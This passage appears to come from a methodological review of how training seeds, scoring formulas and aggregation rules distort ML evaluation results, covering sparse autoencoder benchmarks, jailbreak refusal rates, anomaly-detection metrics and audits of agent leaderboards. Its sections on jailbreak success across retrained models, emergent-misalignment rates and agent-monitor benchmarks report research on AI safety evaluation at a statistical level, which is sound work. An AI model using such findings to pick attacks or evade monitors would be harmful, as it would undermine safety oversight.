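- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most closely tied to one concept and checks whether this damages recognition of that concept more than of related ones.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) removes latents tied to a misleading cue, such as gender, and measures how far this corrects a classifier that relied on the cue.
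- RAVEL edits latents to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others.
- Automated interpretation asks a language model to describe latents, and a second one to predict from the descriptions when they will be active.

Chanin ran every test five times on the same published SAE, so all the variation came from the tests:

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
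|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If *s* is the standard deviation of a single score, the *t* multiplier of 2.78 for five runs gives

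minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × *s* = 3.93*s*

For TPP with 50 latents, if an SAE has the average score of 0.094, a rival would have to score about 0.177, nearly twice as much. On sae-probes, a difference of 0.01 would be enough.

Averaging several runs of the test lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula it is 2.3*s* with three runs per SAE and 1.5*s* with five. (The paper's text gives 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which do not follow from the formula.)

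The thresholds also transfer less well to other SAEs than the paper suggests. Chanin repeated the experiment on three other SAEs and says the standard deviations differ by up to a factor of about two. But in the detailed results, the standard deviation of TPP with 50 latents is 0.025 on one SAE and 0.003 on another. Developers should therefore measure the noise on the SAEs they are evaluating before relying on a published threshold.

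### Three training seeds for four variants

Rerunning a test with a new seed does not show how an SAE would have scored if its developers had trained it again. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that repeated training runs of the same SAE share only about 30% of their features.

To measure the effect on scores, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, a design in which nested subsets of the latents must each reconstruct the language model's activations on their own. The variants differed only in how many subsets each training step used. Chanin trained every variant with three seeds and scored each of the 12 SAEs at nine points during training, which gave 108 scores per metric. The variance of these scores has three parts:

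| Metric | Between variants | Between training seeds | Within a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| TPP, 10 latents | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Chance alone produces some variance between variants. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials, so Chanin took 20% as the standard for reliable evidence. Only seven of 34 metrics met it. Four of them are basic measures, such as reconstruction error, and the others are two versions of sae-probes and the RAVEL disentangle score. The standard is strict, because it excludes another twelve metrics with shares between 10% and 20%, even though pure noise exceeds 10% only about 2% of the time.

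The simulation has a weakness, however. It treats all 108 scores as independent, although the nine scores from one training run share the luck of that run. A fairer test compares variants with seeds directly. An average over three seeds retains a third of the seed variance, so if the variants were equally good, the ratio

3 × variance between variants / variance between seeds

would be around 1. With four variants and three seeds, it must exceed 4.07 to be significant at the 5% level. The ratio is about 10 for sae-probes with one latent but only about 3 for the RAVEL score, which therefore probably does not belong among the seven. KL divergence, which measures how much the SAE's reconstruction alters the language model's predictions, passes with a ratio of about 9, although Chanin counts it only as weak evidence.

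On nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR and TPP at their usual setting of 10 latents, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner among the four variants. A developer who trained each variant once could have reported any of three winners on these metrics. Nine is not a surprising number, because if winners were random, three seeds would produce three different winners with probability ¾ × ½, or 37.5%, which is about 13 of the 34 metrics. Chanin makes the same point and treats the nine metrics as an illustration of the noise, not as separate evidence for it.

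On another nine metrics, the same variant won on every seed. Chance alone would produce about two such metrics, though several of the nine measure nearly the same thing. A metric can also have a consistent winner without measuring quality. The same variant won every time on TPP with 500 latents, but TPP scores at that setting fall as an SAE trains, which would mean that more training makes an SAE worse.

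### Scores for explanations of features

Papers often use automated interpretation scores as evidence that a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) features make sense to people. The score depends on which model explains the features, which texts it sees, and how it words the explanation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) varied these choices for SAEs on two language models.

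They tested four scoring methods. Simulation predicts how active a feature is on each token, and detection predicts which texts activate it. Fuzzing asks whether marked tokens fit the explanation. Purity measures whether a feature's strong activations are limited to the concept described. For each method, they calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features:

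intraclass correlation = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes, and about 0 if the old scores do not help to predict the new ones. These are the results for the smaller model, Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
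| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

A new random draw almost completely changed how features ranked on simulation and purity scores. For every method except fuzzing, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random selections would. Someone who chooses features by their scores, for example to steer a model's behaviour, will mostly choose features that scored well by chance.

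van der Ben and colleagues draw a broader conclusion about SAE architectures. The four pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than architecture did on every scoring method. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% and architecture for less than 7%. They infer that researchers who use one collection of texts and one draw cannot reliably attribute a difference in scores to architecture.

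This doesn't quite follow when researchers compare average scores. The shares describe variance in the scores of single features, and much of the chance variation in those scores cancels out in an average over hundreds of features. In Chanin's five reseeds, the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.004, although each run drew a new sample of 1,000 latents. The largest difference van der Ben and colleagues found between architectures on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, in simulation scores. With at least 100 features per SAE, that is at least three standard errors. The difference could still be due to chance variation in training, since each architecture had only one trained SAE.

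Changing the collection of texts is a more serious problem because it can shift every feature's score in the same direction. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections. Two papers could therefore report scores that differ by 0.14 for identical SAEs, and averaging over more features would not remove the difference. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the texts, the number of draws and the explaining model, along with at least one measure of stability.

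### Refusal after retraining

Safety researchers have recently begun to measure how much refusal depends on the training seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 language models of 1 billion parameters, which other researchers had pretrained using three seeds for each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and collected 20 responses from every resulting model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

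With over 64,000 responses per model, sampling noise in a model's average rate of non-refusal is at most about 0.2 points. But a single model's rate typically differed from the average for its dataset by 3.44 points. The averages for the 25 datasets had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so random variation in training affected the rate about as much as the choice of dataset did. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. The true error rate is probably a little higher, because each single model is included in the average it is checked against.

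The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough estimates, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the dataset. If they are about right, changing only the safety-training seed gives non-refusal rates a standard deviation of about 2 points. A team that runs two equally good safety-training methods once each on the same pretrained model should then expect a difference of around 3 points by chance.

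The pretraining run had a much larger effect on which jailbreaks worked:

| | New safety-training seed | New pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of non-refusal rates across prompts | 0.984 | 0.811 |
| Best of 91 jailbreak templates stays best | 67% | 27% |
| A lead of 10 to 20 points between two templates reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% |

If a paper tests attacks on only one model, its ranking of them may therefore hold only for that training run. Repeating only the safety training, which takes much less compute than pretraining, would miss most of this variation.

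Fixing the seed does not solve the problem either. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with its original seed. After safety training, models from the three runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same dataset and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Graphics cards do not always calculate in the same order, which causes tiny differences that presumably grow during training.

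The absolute rates may be unreliable because the judge missed many refusals. The average non-refusal rate was 52.8% according to the judge, but fell to 27.8% after a check against human labels. In the human labels for four of the models, models from the same pretraining run were still more alike.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, and its effect varies with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two harmless datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and measured how often the models fulfilled 440 unsafe requests. In the widest case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Random sampling of responses probably explains only part of that gap. If a fixed model fulfilled about 78% of the requests on average, sampling would give its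 measured rate a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five evaluations would typically span no more than 4.6 points. But the 9-point gap is the largest of many, so it overstates the usual effect of the seed.

Some measures vary more between seeds than others. *Safety for Whom? (2026)* compares two seeds for each of three ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse. Across 12 stages of training, the largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe responses to harmful prompts and 8.0 points for refusals of harmless prompts. A claim that a new method reduces unnecessary refusals by 5 points would need more seeds than a similar claim about unsafe responses.

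Retesting a fixed model usually changes its average much less than retraining does, even when many individual verdicts change. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen tested four models on 876 harmful prompts with five sampling seeds. At temperature 0, the verdict changed on 5% to 12% of prompts because of small hardware differences and inconsistent judging. At temperature 1, it changed on 13% to 24%. But these changes mostly cancel out in the average. If 24% of the 876 prompts produced a harmful response half the time and the others never changed, the overall rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

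Less is known about seeds in emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow task to behave badly on unrelated ones. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual misalignment rates depend on a small set of questions, the judge and the threshold for calling a response misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data also matter a great deal. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports averages over three seeds and finds that fine-tuning shifts the rates in the same direction at thresholds from 50 to 90, although the rates themselves vary. Readers would also need the spread between seeds to judge whether one dataset causes more misalignment than another.

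### The case for a single run

Repeated training can be extremely expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics card. Training two such models three times each would take about 90,000 hours. Requiring that of every paper would restrict pretraining research to a few rich laboratories.

For smaller experiments, the compute needed for extra seeds depends on how researchers divide their budget between training and testing. Chanin also compared four very different SAEs with one training seed each, because each took 12 hours to train on an H100 and more seeds seemed to require too much compute. Two more seeds for each SAE would have added 96 hours of training. Chanin spent 500 to 650 hours testing SAEs at many points during training, so adding these seeds and testing them only at the end would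 probably have increased total compute by less than a fifth.

One run is often enough to establish the direction of a very large effect, but a smaller effect can require more. In all 20 of the main fine-tuning runs by Fraser and colleagues, the model became substantially more harmful, so any one of them would have supported the right conclusion, though without a precise estimate of the increase. The same study found a smaller effect of temperature. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one seed could have found the opposite.

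A single run is also enough for a claim about one released model, because the training seed is part of the model under test. An evaluator can bound the noise from sampling the model's responses without repeating the evaluation, because on fixed prompts that noise is at most the ordinary standard error of the failure rate.

No formula bounds the effect of retraining in this way, but a researcher could measure it once on a small experiment and apply the result to a larger one. If the standard deviation between runs is 3.44 points, as in the experiment with 150 models, two single runs must differ by about 9.5 points to be significantly different. But the spread may change from one experiment to the next. Zhan and colleagues retrained regression models 50 times at each of nine training-set sizes. At the worst size on a dataset of bicycle rentals, one method's single runs had a typical error of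 93.6% of the average score and came within 10% of that average 5.9% of the time. The spread was smaller with either less or more data, so a pilot study with less data could have missed the problem.

### What three seeds can establish

Three seeds are much better than one because they give some indication of the spread, but a poor one, as the following figures for normally distributed results show. *s* is the standard deviation estimated from the runs, and σ is the true one.

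| Seeds per method | 95% interval for σ | Smallest significant difference | True difference detected 80% of the time | Chance that the next run falls outside the range so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5*s* to 6.3*s* | 2.3*s* | 3.1σ | 50% |
| 5 | 0.6*s* to 2.9*s* | 1.5*s* | 2.0σ | 33% |
| 10 | 0.7*s* to 1.8*s* | 0.9*s* | 1.3σ | 18% |

With three seeds, the true spread could be six times the estimate. Many papers shade the area between the lowest and highest run on their graphs. With three runs, that band has only a 50% chance of containing a fourth run.

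A win on all three seeds, often cited as proof that a method is better, is weak evidence unless the margins are large compared with the spread across seeds. If two methods are equally good, a particular one will win on all three seeds one time in eight.

Researchers would need about 17 seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the standard deviation between runs. In the jailbreak experiment with 150 models, that difference is 3.44 points in non-refusal, which many researchers would consider worth reporting.

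If the spread across seeds is similar for all methods, researchers can estimate it more precisely by pooling the methods' estimates. Chanin's four variants with three seeds each then give a 95% interval for σ of about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate, much narrower than the interval from one variant. Chang and colleagues had only three pretraining seeds per dataset, but they could combine the results from 25 datasets. Pooling does not reduce the uncertainty in each method's average, which still comes from three runs.

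## Published results that were recomputed

When two scores come from different formulas, someone has to recompute them or check whether the published values are possible, because running more seeds doesn't remove the difference between the formulas. Researchers have done this in several fields, mostly outside AI safety, and the same arithmetic applies to safety benchmarks.

### Two formulas for explained variance

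A sparse autoencoder loses some information when it rewrites a model's activations. Researchers usually report how much it keeps as explained variance, which is 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). They use two formulas for FVU. If *x*<sub>n</sub> is the activation on token *n*, *x̂*<sub>n</sub> is the SAE's reconstruction of it and *μ* is the mean activation, the formulas are

ratio of sums = Σ ‖*x*<sub>n</sub> − *x̂*<sub>n</sub>‖² / Σ ‖*x*<sub>n</sub> − *μ*‖²

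mean of ratios = (1/*N*) Σ [‖*x*<sub>n</sub> − *x̂*<sub>n</sub>‖² / ‖*x*<sub>n</sub> − *μ*‖²]

The ratio of sums and the mean of ratios can give different values for the variance an SAE explains. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 4 and a squared error of 2. The ratio of sums is 12/104, so the SAE explains 88% of the variance. The mean of ratios is (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, which gives 70%.

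An interpretability researcher mixed the two formulas when he compared SAEs with clustering, a much simpler method that replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. He reported online that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents per token could match it. Clustering in effect uses one latent per token, so this would have been a poor result for SAEs. But he had computed the clustering scores himself as a ratio of sums and taken the SAE scores from SAEBench, which then used the mean of ratios, as did the popular SAE library SAELens. When he learned of the difference, he replaced the figures and marked the claim as no longer true.

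Comparisons between SAEs are mostly reliable if they use the same formula throughout. The researcher plotted several SAEs under both formulas and found the two FVUs roughly proportional, so either formula would rank the SAEs in about the same order. The constant of proportionality differed between layers 3 and 4 of the model, which makes comparisons across layers less reliable.

The covariance formula for pooled and averaged scores explains why. Here it becomes

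ratio of sums − mean of ratios = covariance of squared distance and per-token ratio / mean squared distance

The two formulas agree if an SAE's reconstruction error, relative to an activation's distance from the mean, is the same for activations near the mean and far from it. Their results are roughly proportional across the SAEs he plotted, which suggests that these SAEs reconstruct one group better than the other to a similar degree. Clustering may differ in this respect, so the choice of formula could still affect how it compares with SAEs, even when both are scored with the same formula.

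Other researchers disagreed about whether the mean of ratios was a bug. One objected that it isn't a fraction of the variance, and that its denominator can be almost zero for a token very close to the mean. The researcher who had made the mistake also preferred the ratio of sums, but thought most people saw the two as alternative definitions. He and SAEBench's developers were discussing a change that might offer both. Anyone who reuses an explained variance from SAEBench or SAELens needs to know which formula that version of the software used.

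Two recent papers print slightly different ratios of sums. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) divides the mean squared error by the variance of the data. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the variance of the errors by the variance of the data. If a sparse autoencoder missed every activation by the same amount in the same direction, the errors would have no variance, and the second formula would give it a perfect score.

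The ratio of sums has a weakness of its own when one direction dominates the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits FVU into the part along the direction of greatest variance, which has a share *w* of the total, and the rest:

total FVU = *w* × FVU in that direction + (1 − *w*) × FVU in all the others

The paper's SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall, but outside a single dominant direction they left 33.0% of the variance unexplained. That direction must therefore hold about 99.9% of the total variance. If a new SAE halved the error in all the other directions, explained variance would rise only from 99.96% to 99.98%, which most readers would take for a rounding difference.

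### Scores that no confusion matrix can produce

The clustering claim was easy to correct because the activations were available. Often, only a few scores and the size of the test set are published. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) showed that these can be enough to prove that a published evaluation contains an error.

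The counts in a confusion matrix are whole numbers, so if a test set has 20 positives, recall must be a multiple of 0.05 and cannot be 0.93. Several scores together are a stricter check, because the same matrix has to produce all of them. For *p* positives and *n* negatives, Fazekas and Kovács look for any combination of 0 to *p* true positives and 0 to *n* true negatives that would give every reported score after rounding. To save time, they try each possible number of true positives and solve for the true negatives.

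An example in their own paper shows how sensitive the test is. They report that, for 1,000 positives and 6,000 negatives, 743 true positives and 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives fit an accuracy of 0.6801, an F1 of 0.4004 and a negative predictive value (the share of unflagged items that are truly negative) of 0.9401. Those counts do give the reported F1 and negative predictive value, but the accuracy comes to about 0.682. The printed accuracy is presumably a typo, which the test would have caught.

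The test has to match the way the paper combined its scores, because an average over folds can take values that a pooled score can't. Suppose 20 positives are split into five folds of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. A classifier that misses one positive in the smallest fold has an average recall of (2/3 + 4)/5, which rounds to 0.93, a value that pooled recall over 20 positives can't take. For pooled scores, Fazekas and Kovács need only the total counts. For averages, they use integer programming, a method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of constraints. This works only for accuracy, recall, the true-negative rate and balanced accuracy, so they can't test averaged F1. If a paper doesn't say how it combined the folds, they test both possibilities.

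They first used the idea on algorithms that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Researchers had published hundreds of these algorithms and ranked many of them on a dataset called DRIVE, which has a fixed set of 20 test images. The useful part of each image is a disc, and the dark area around it makes up about 30% of the pixels. Any algorithm can tell that this area contains no vessels. Some papers counted only pixels in the disc and others counted all of them, usually without saying which. An algorithm that is right on 95% of the pixels in the disc would score

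0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 100% = 96.5%

over the whole image. A paper could thus report a gain of 1.5 points over an equally good rival just by counting the dark border.

*A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021) applied the test to 100 papers. In Fazekas and Kovács's later summary, about 30% of the scores fitted neither way of counting, and each of the rest fitted only one. The papers therefore ranked scores that were not comparable, and a high rank could reflect the counted border instead of a better algorithm. After the scores were corrected to exclude border pixels, the best accuracy was 0.9582. The border did not affect recall because it contains no vessels, and scores computed inside the disc needed no correction.

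Fazekas and Kovács also used the same method to find a different kind of fault. Several papers had reported almost perfect predictions of premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus, using a dataset with 38 positive and 262 negative records. One of them reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a recall of 0.9139 and a true-negative rate of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. There are 918 ways to divide the records into five folds of equal size with positives in at least two folds, and none could produce those averages. The averages are possible with 244 positives, the number the paper had after adding artificial examples modelled on the real ones.

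Other researchers had already reimplemented the methods from 11 such papers and concluded that the original researchers had probably added the artificial examples before dividing the data. Doing so puts near-copies of training examples in the test folds, which is a form of data leakage because information about the test data reaches the model during training. Fazekas and Kovács cite a 2023 survey of leakage by Kapoor and Narayanan among the warnings of a reproducibility crisis in machine learning. Leakage and aggregation faults can both inflate a gain. Anyone who has the individual predictions can correct an aggregation fault by recomputing the score, but leakage changes the predictions themselves, so researchers have to train and test the model again.

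In a third field, the classification of skin lesions, Fazekas and Kovács looked at ten of the most cited papers. Seven gave enough detail to test. Two had no inconsistent scores, three had a few that could be typos, and two had more serious problems. One of those two reported accuracies higher than both recall and the true-negative rate, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. The other had computed each metric with each class as the positive one and then averaged the results by class size. That turns recall into accuracy, since

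(*p* × recall + *n* × true-negative rate) / (*p* + *n*) = accuracy

Later papers had copied scores from both papers into their own comparisons.

An inconsistency proves there is an error, unlike a statistical test result, but it doesn't show whether the error is in the scores or in the description of the experiment. Passing the consistency test is weak evidence that a score is right. The test rules out 80 of the 101 possible two-decimal values of recall when there are 20 positives, but none when there are 100 or more, although a combination of scores can still fail. The method is therefore most useful for safety benchmarks with few attacks. It can't check the average of a judge's ratings, because that average isn't calculated from a confusion matrix.

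### Random scores that rivalled published detectors

Time-series anomaly detectors look for unusual stretches in a stream of measurements, such as spacecraft telemetry. For years, researchers reported high and rising F1 scores on standard datasets. Before scoring, most applied a rule called point adjustment, which counts every point in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to alert an operator.

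The rule gives a detector that flags points at random a large number of true positives it didn't earn. If it flags each point with probability *q*, it hits an anomaly of *L* points with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>L</sup>, the same formula as for *L* independent attempts at a jailbreak. Suppose a series has 10,000 points, 500 of them anomalous, and the detector flags 2% of all points at random. Its F1 without adjustment is about 0.03. With adjustment, F1 depends on how the 500 points are grouped:

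| Length of each anomaly | Chance of hitting it | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2% | 0.03 |
| 10 points | 18% | 0.23 |
| 100 points | 87% | 0.77 |
| 500 points | almost 100% | 0.84 |

In the last row, a detector that flagged only 1% of points would reach an even higher F1, about 0.91, because it would raise half as many false alarms and still almost always hit the anomaly.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem on real datasets in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021). *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) summarises their results: on most of the datasets, random scores had a higher adjusted F1 than the leading published methods, but the lowest F1 without adjustment. Adjusted F1 was therefore no evidence that the published gains were real, because a method no better than chance could have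 produced the same numbers. The gains could still have been real, since some of the methods do find anomalies better than chance.

Kim and colleagues proposed adjusting an anomaly only if the detector flags at least *K*% of its points, and comparing new methods with an untrained model. In *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), Sørbø and Ruocco point to a simpler cause of the inflation. Precision rises along with recall because the adjustment adds true positives before precision is calculated. Calculating precision first would avoid this. In the row with anomalies of 100 points, precision before adjustment is 5%, which combined with the adjusted recall of 87% gives an F1 of 0.09 instead of 0.77. For cases in which one warning during an anomaly is enough, Sørbø and Ruocco recommend a composite F-score that avoids this inflation. The same precaution would suit agent-monitor benchmarks, such as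 *StepShield*, that credit a detector for an alarm at any step of a session.

The field moved to new metrics, and Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random scores could still do well on them. The main test used 250 series, each with one anomaly that typically covered 0.34% of the points. Lyu ran 41 detectors with no skill on every series and counted how often the best of *N* attempts reached at least 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors:

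| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which credits flags near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues' adjusted F1, *K* = 50% | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| AUPRC | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The new metrics mostly work as intended with a single attempt, but affiliation F1 and AUROC fail with many. AUROC fails because all the positive points in a series are contiguous, which makes it about as noisy as on a test set with a single positive. The AUPRC of random scores stays close to its floor, the tiny share of points that are anomalous. Lyu concludes that researchers should report single runs or state *N*, and should prefer metrics based on precision and recall.

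The first recommendation is better supported than the second. Lyu chose the best attempt separately for each series, while a researcher who picks a lucky seed normally has to use it for the whole dataset. If random AUROCs were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every series, their average over 250 series would have a standard deviation of about 0.018, and the best of 41 attempts would average about 0.54. The 90% criterion also makes AUPRC look better. If the best real detector has an AUROC of 0.95, a random one needs 0.855 to qualify, which is 79% of the real detector's lead over chance. Chance-level AUPRC is near zero, so a random detector needs almost 90% of the real detector's lead. Both effects make the gap between the two metrics look larger than it would be in an ordinary paper.

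### A gain that held up

Pathologists' scans of tissue slides can contain blurred areas, pen marks, folds and air bubbles. One published method finds these faults by training a model on clean tissue and flagging whatever the model reconstructs badly. Its developers reported that F1 rose from 0.750 to 0.784 when they added a contrastive term, a training objective that pushes the model's representations of clean and faulty tissue apart. They had not released their code, so Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, rebuilt the method from its description and tested it on the same 24 slides.

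The score is a pooled F1 over all the pixels. Pooling avoids the undefined scores that the 11 slides without faults could produce, but it gives slides with large faults most of the weight. Four slides hold 70% of the faulty pixels that count towards the score. Moutselos and Maglogiannis measure the effect with

effective number of slides = (Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>²

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the number of such pixels on slide *i*. The result is 6.2, so the test set has millions of pixels but about as much information as six equally weighted slides.

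To get an interval, they drew 24 slides at random with replacement, 20,000 times, and recomputed the pooled F1 of both versions on the same draw each time:

| | Published F1 | Recomputed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the contrastive term | 0.750 | 0.673 |
| With it | 0.784 | 0.688 |
| With it, second training seed | – | 0.692 |
| GrandQC, a rival method | 0.762 | 0.755 |

The contrastive term raised F1 by 0.016, with a 95% interval from 0.0035 to 0.034. With the second seed, the gain was 0.019, and its interval also excluded zero. The interval for the improved method's F1 was much wider, from 0.468 to 0.843, so pairing the two methods' results removed most of the uncertainty in the comparison.

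The recomputed gain was in the same direction as the published one, but about half the size. This may be partly because the rebuilt method had only 2,185 patches of clean tissue to train on, against 63,000 in the original. The agreement between seeds is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Moutselos and Maglogiannis retrained only the version with the contrastive term. They measured both gains against the same single run of the version without it, so an unusually poor result in that run would have inflated both. However, the two runs with the term differed by only 0.0035, so chance in training is unlikely to explain a gain four or five times as large.

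The original explanation for the gain was less well supported. The developers had added the term to help with folds and air bubbles, which look like clean tissue, but the only clear improvement was on pen marks.

The reconstruction did not support the published claim to beat GrandQC. GrandQC was ahead of the rebuilt method by 0.062, with an interval from −0.068 to 0.213, so the slides are not enough to determine which method is better. The result also depends on how GrandQC's flags for dark spots and foreign objects are scored, since the human annotations don't include that category. GrandQC's F1 is 0.755 if these flags count as faults and 0.691, almost the same as the rebuilt method's, if they don't.

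Another choice changed the denominator. Any version of the method has to ignore the empty background of a slide, but the published description leaves out how to do this. Moutselos and Maglogiannis used colour and brightness to find the tissue. Blur washes out colour, so their filter discarded 41.4% of the blurred pixels but only 2.6% of the air-bubble pixels. The method found 89.2% of the remaining blurred pixels, or 52.7% of all blurred pixels. A safety benchmark could have the same problem if it drops responses that its judge can't parse, since garbled responses may be much more common under some attacks than others.

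### An audit that tested its own scorer

On leaderboards for AI agents, software decides whether each task succeeded, which adds another possible source of error. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) audited nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It confirmed that in four of them, answers or other restricted information had at some point leaked into the agents' prompts or other parts of the test software. The audit did not measure how much this leakage raised any agent's score.

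Yang and colleagues also re-examined a claim about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Earlier researchers had reported that models were better at naming the files that needed fixing on it than on outside tasks, which could mean that the models had memorised the benchmark. Yang and colleagues matched benchmark bugs with similar bugs from the same software projects and removed pairs in which either bug report revealed the answer. On the remaining 100 pairs, GPT-4.1's three guesses included a correct file for 71% of the benchmark bugs and 61% of the others.

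They averaged the differences in two ways, once over the 100 pairs and once over the ten projects that the pairs came from:

| GPT-4.1 | Average over pairs | Average over projects |
|---|---|---|
| Right file among three guesses | 10.0 points (−3.0 to 23.0) | 10.9 points (−11.6 to 33.4) |
| Right file as first guess | 16.0 points (2.0 to 30.0) | 13.8 points (−5.1 to 32.8) |

The main result, in the first row, is inconclusive under both methods. On the first guess and two other secondary measures, the interval excludes zero only in the average over pairs, so a paper that reported just those three could have claimed a significant gap. The estimates hardly changed between methods. The intervals grew mainly because the second method treats the ten projects as the independent units, while the first treats all 100 pairs as independent. The choice of method therefore affects the error bars more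 than the average here, and a gap of around ten points may well be real.

For their audit, Yang and colleagues wrote a program to test whether models could reproduce the actual fixes by looking for exact copies of distinctive lines. Before relying on it, they compared its results with human labels. It missed both of the DeepSeek-V4-Flash responses that people judged to be reproductions, and two of the three from GPT-4.1. The two DeepSeek responses it did flag were false alarms. Yang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion from its scores. Five positive responses are too few to estimate the program's recall, but without the check they might have reported that models hardly ever reproduce fixes. They didn't validate the leaderboard's own scorers, so their audit is not evidence that those scorers are wrong.

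### How common the fault is

None of these cases shows what share of published gains an aggregation rule has inflated. The retinal study comes closest because it covered 100 papers, but its rate depends on the dark border peculiar to one dataset. The skin-lesion sample is much too small. Two of its seven testable papers had serious inconsistencies, which would give a 95% Wilson interval of 8% to 64% even if the seven had been chosen at random. They were instead among the most cited in their field, so they may be better or worse than the rest.

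Researchers also tend to recheck results that look strange. They suspected the clustering claim because simple clustering seemed to do implausibly well, and the birth predictions because they were nearly perfect. Few people would investigate a fault that turns a gain of two points into four, because the inflated gain looks like ordinary progress. The usual error is therefore probably smaller than the known cases suggest, and many small errors may have gone unnoticed. Researchers who recompute a result and get the same answer have little to publish, so the literature probably underrepresents confirmed gains like the one in pathology.

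The jailbreak comparison of 0.89 against 0.31, in which one method had 392 attempts per request and the other had one, is also a single case. To estimate how often AI safety papers have such faults, someone would have to draw papers at random, obtain the verdicts on individual items and recompute each headline gain under the rule that fits its claim. About 100 papers would be enough to estimate the share with such faults to within 10 percentage points. Missing verdicts would be a harder problem than sample size, because leaving out papers whose authors can't or won't supply them could bias the estimate.

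## What papers report and what reporting standards require

Readers can recompute a gain only if they know how the researchers calculated it. Three reviews have checked how often papers on benchmarks and shared tests give this kind of information. Their samples differ a lot, but in each one most papers left out something a reader would need.

### Surveys of published practice

Opitz surveyed shared tasks, competitions in which many teams test their systems on the same data. The sample was 42 overview papers for classification tasks, from five years of a language-processing series called SemEval. Only ten of them (23.8%) gave a formula for the metric that ranked the teams, and few explained why the organisers had chosen it:

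| Argument for the metric | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 5 | 11.9% |
| Weak, such as "the labels are imbalanced" | 6 | 14.3% |
| None, or a stock phrase such as "As is standard" | 31 | 73.8% |

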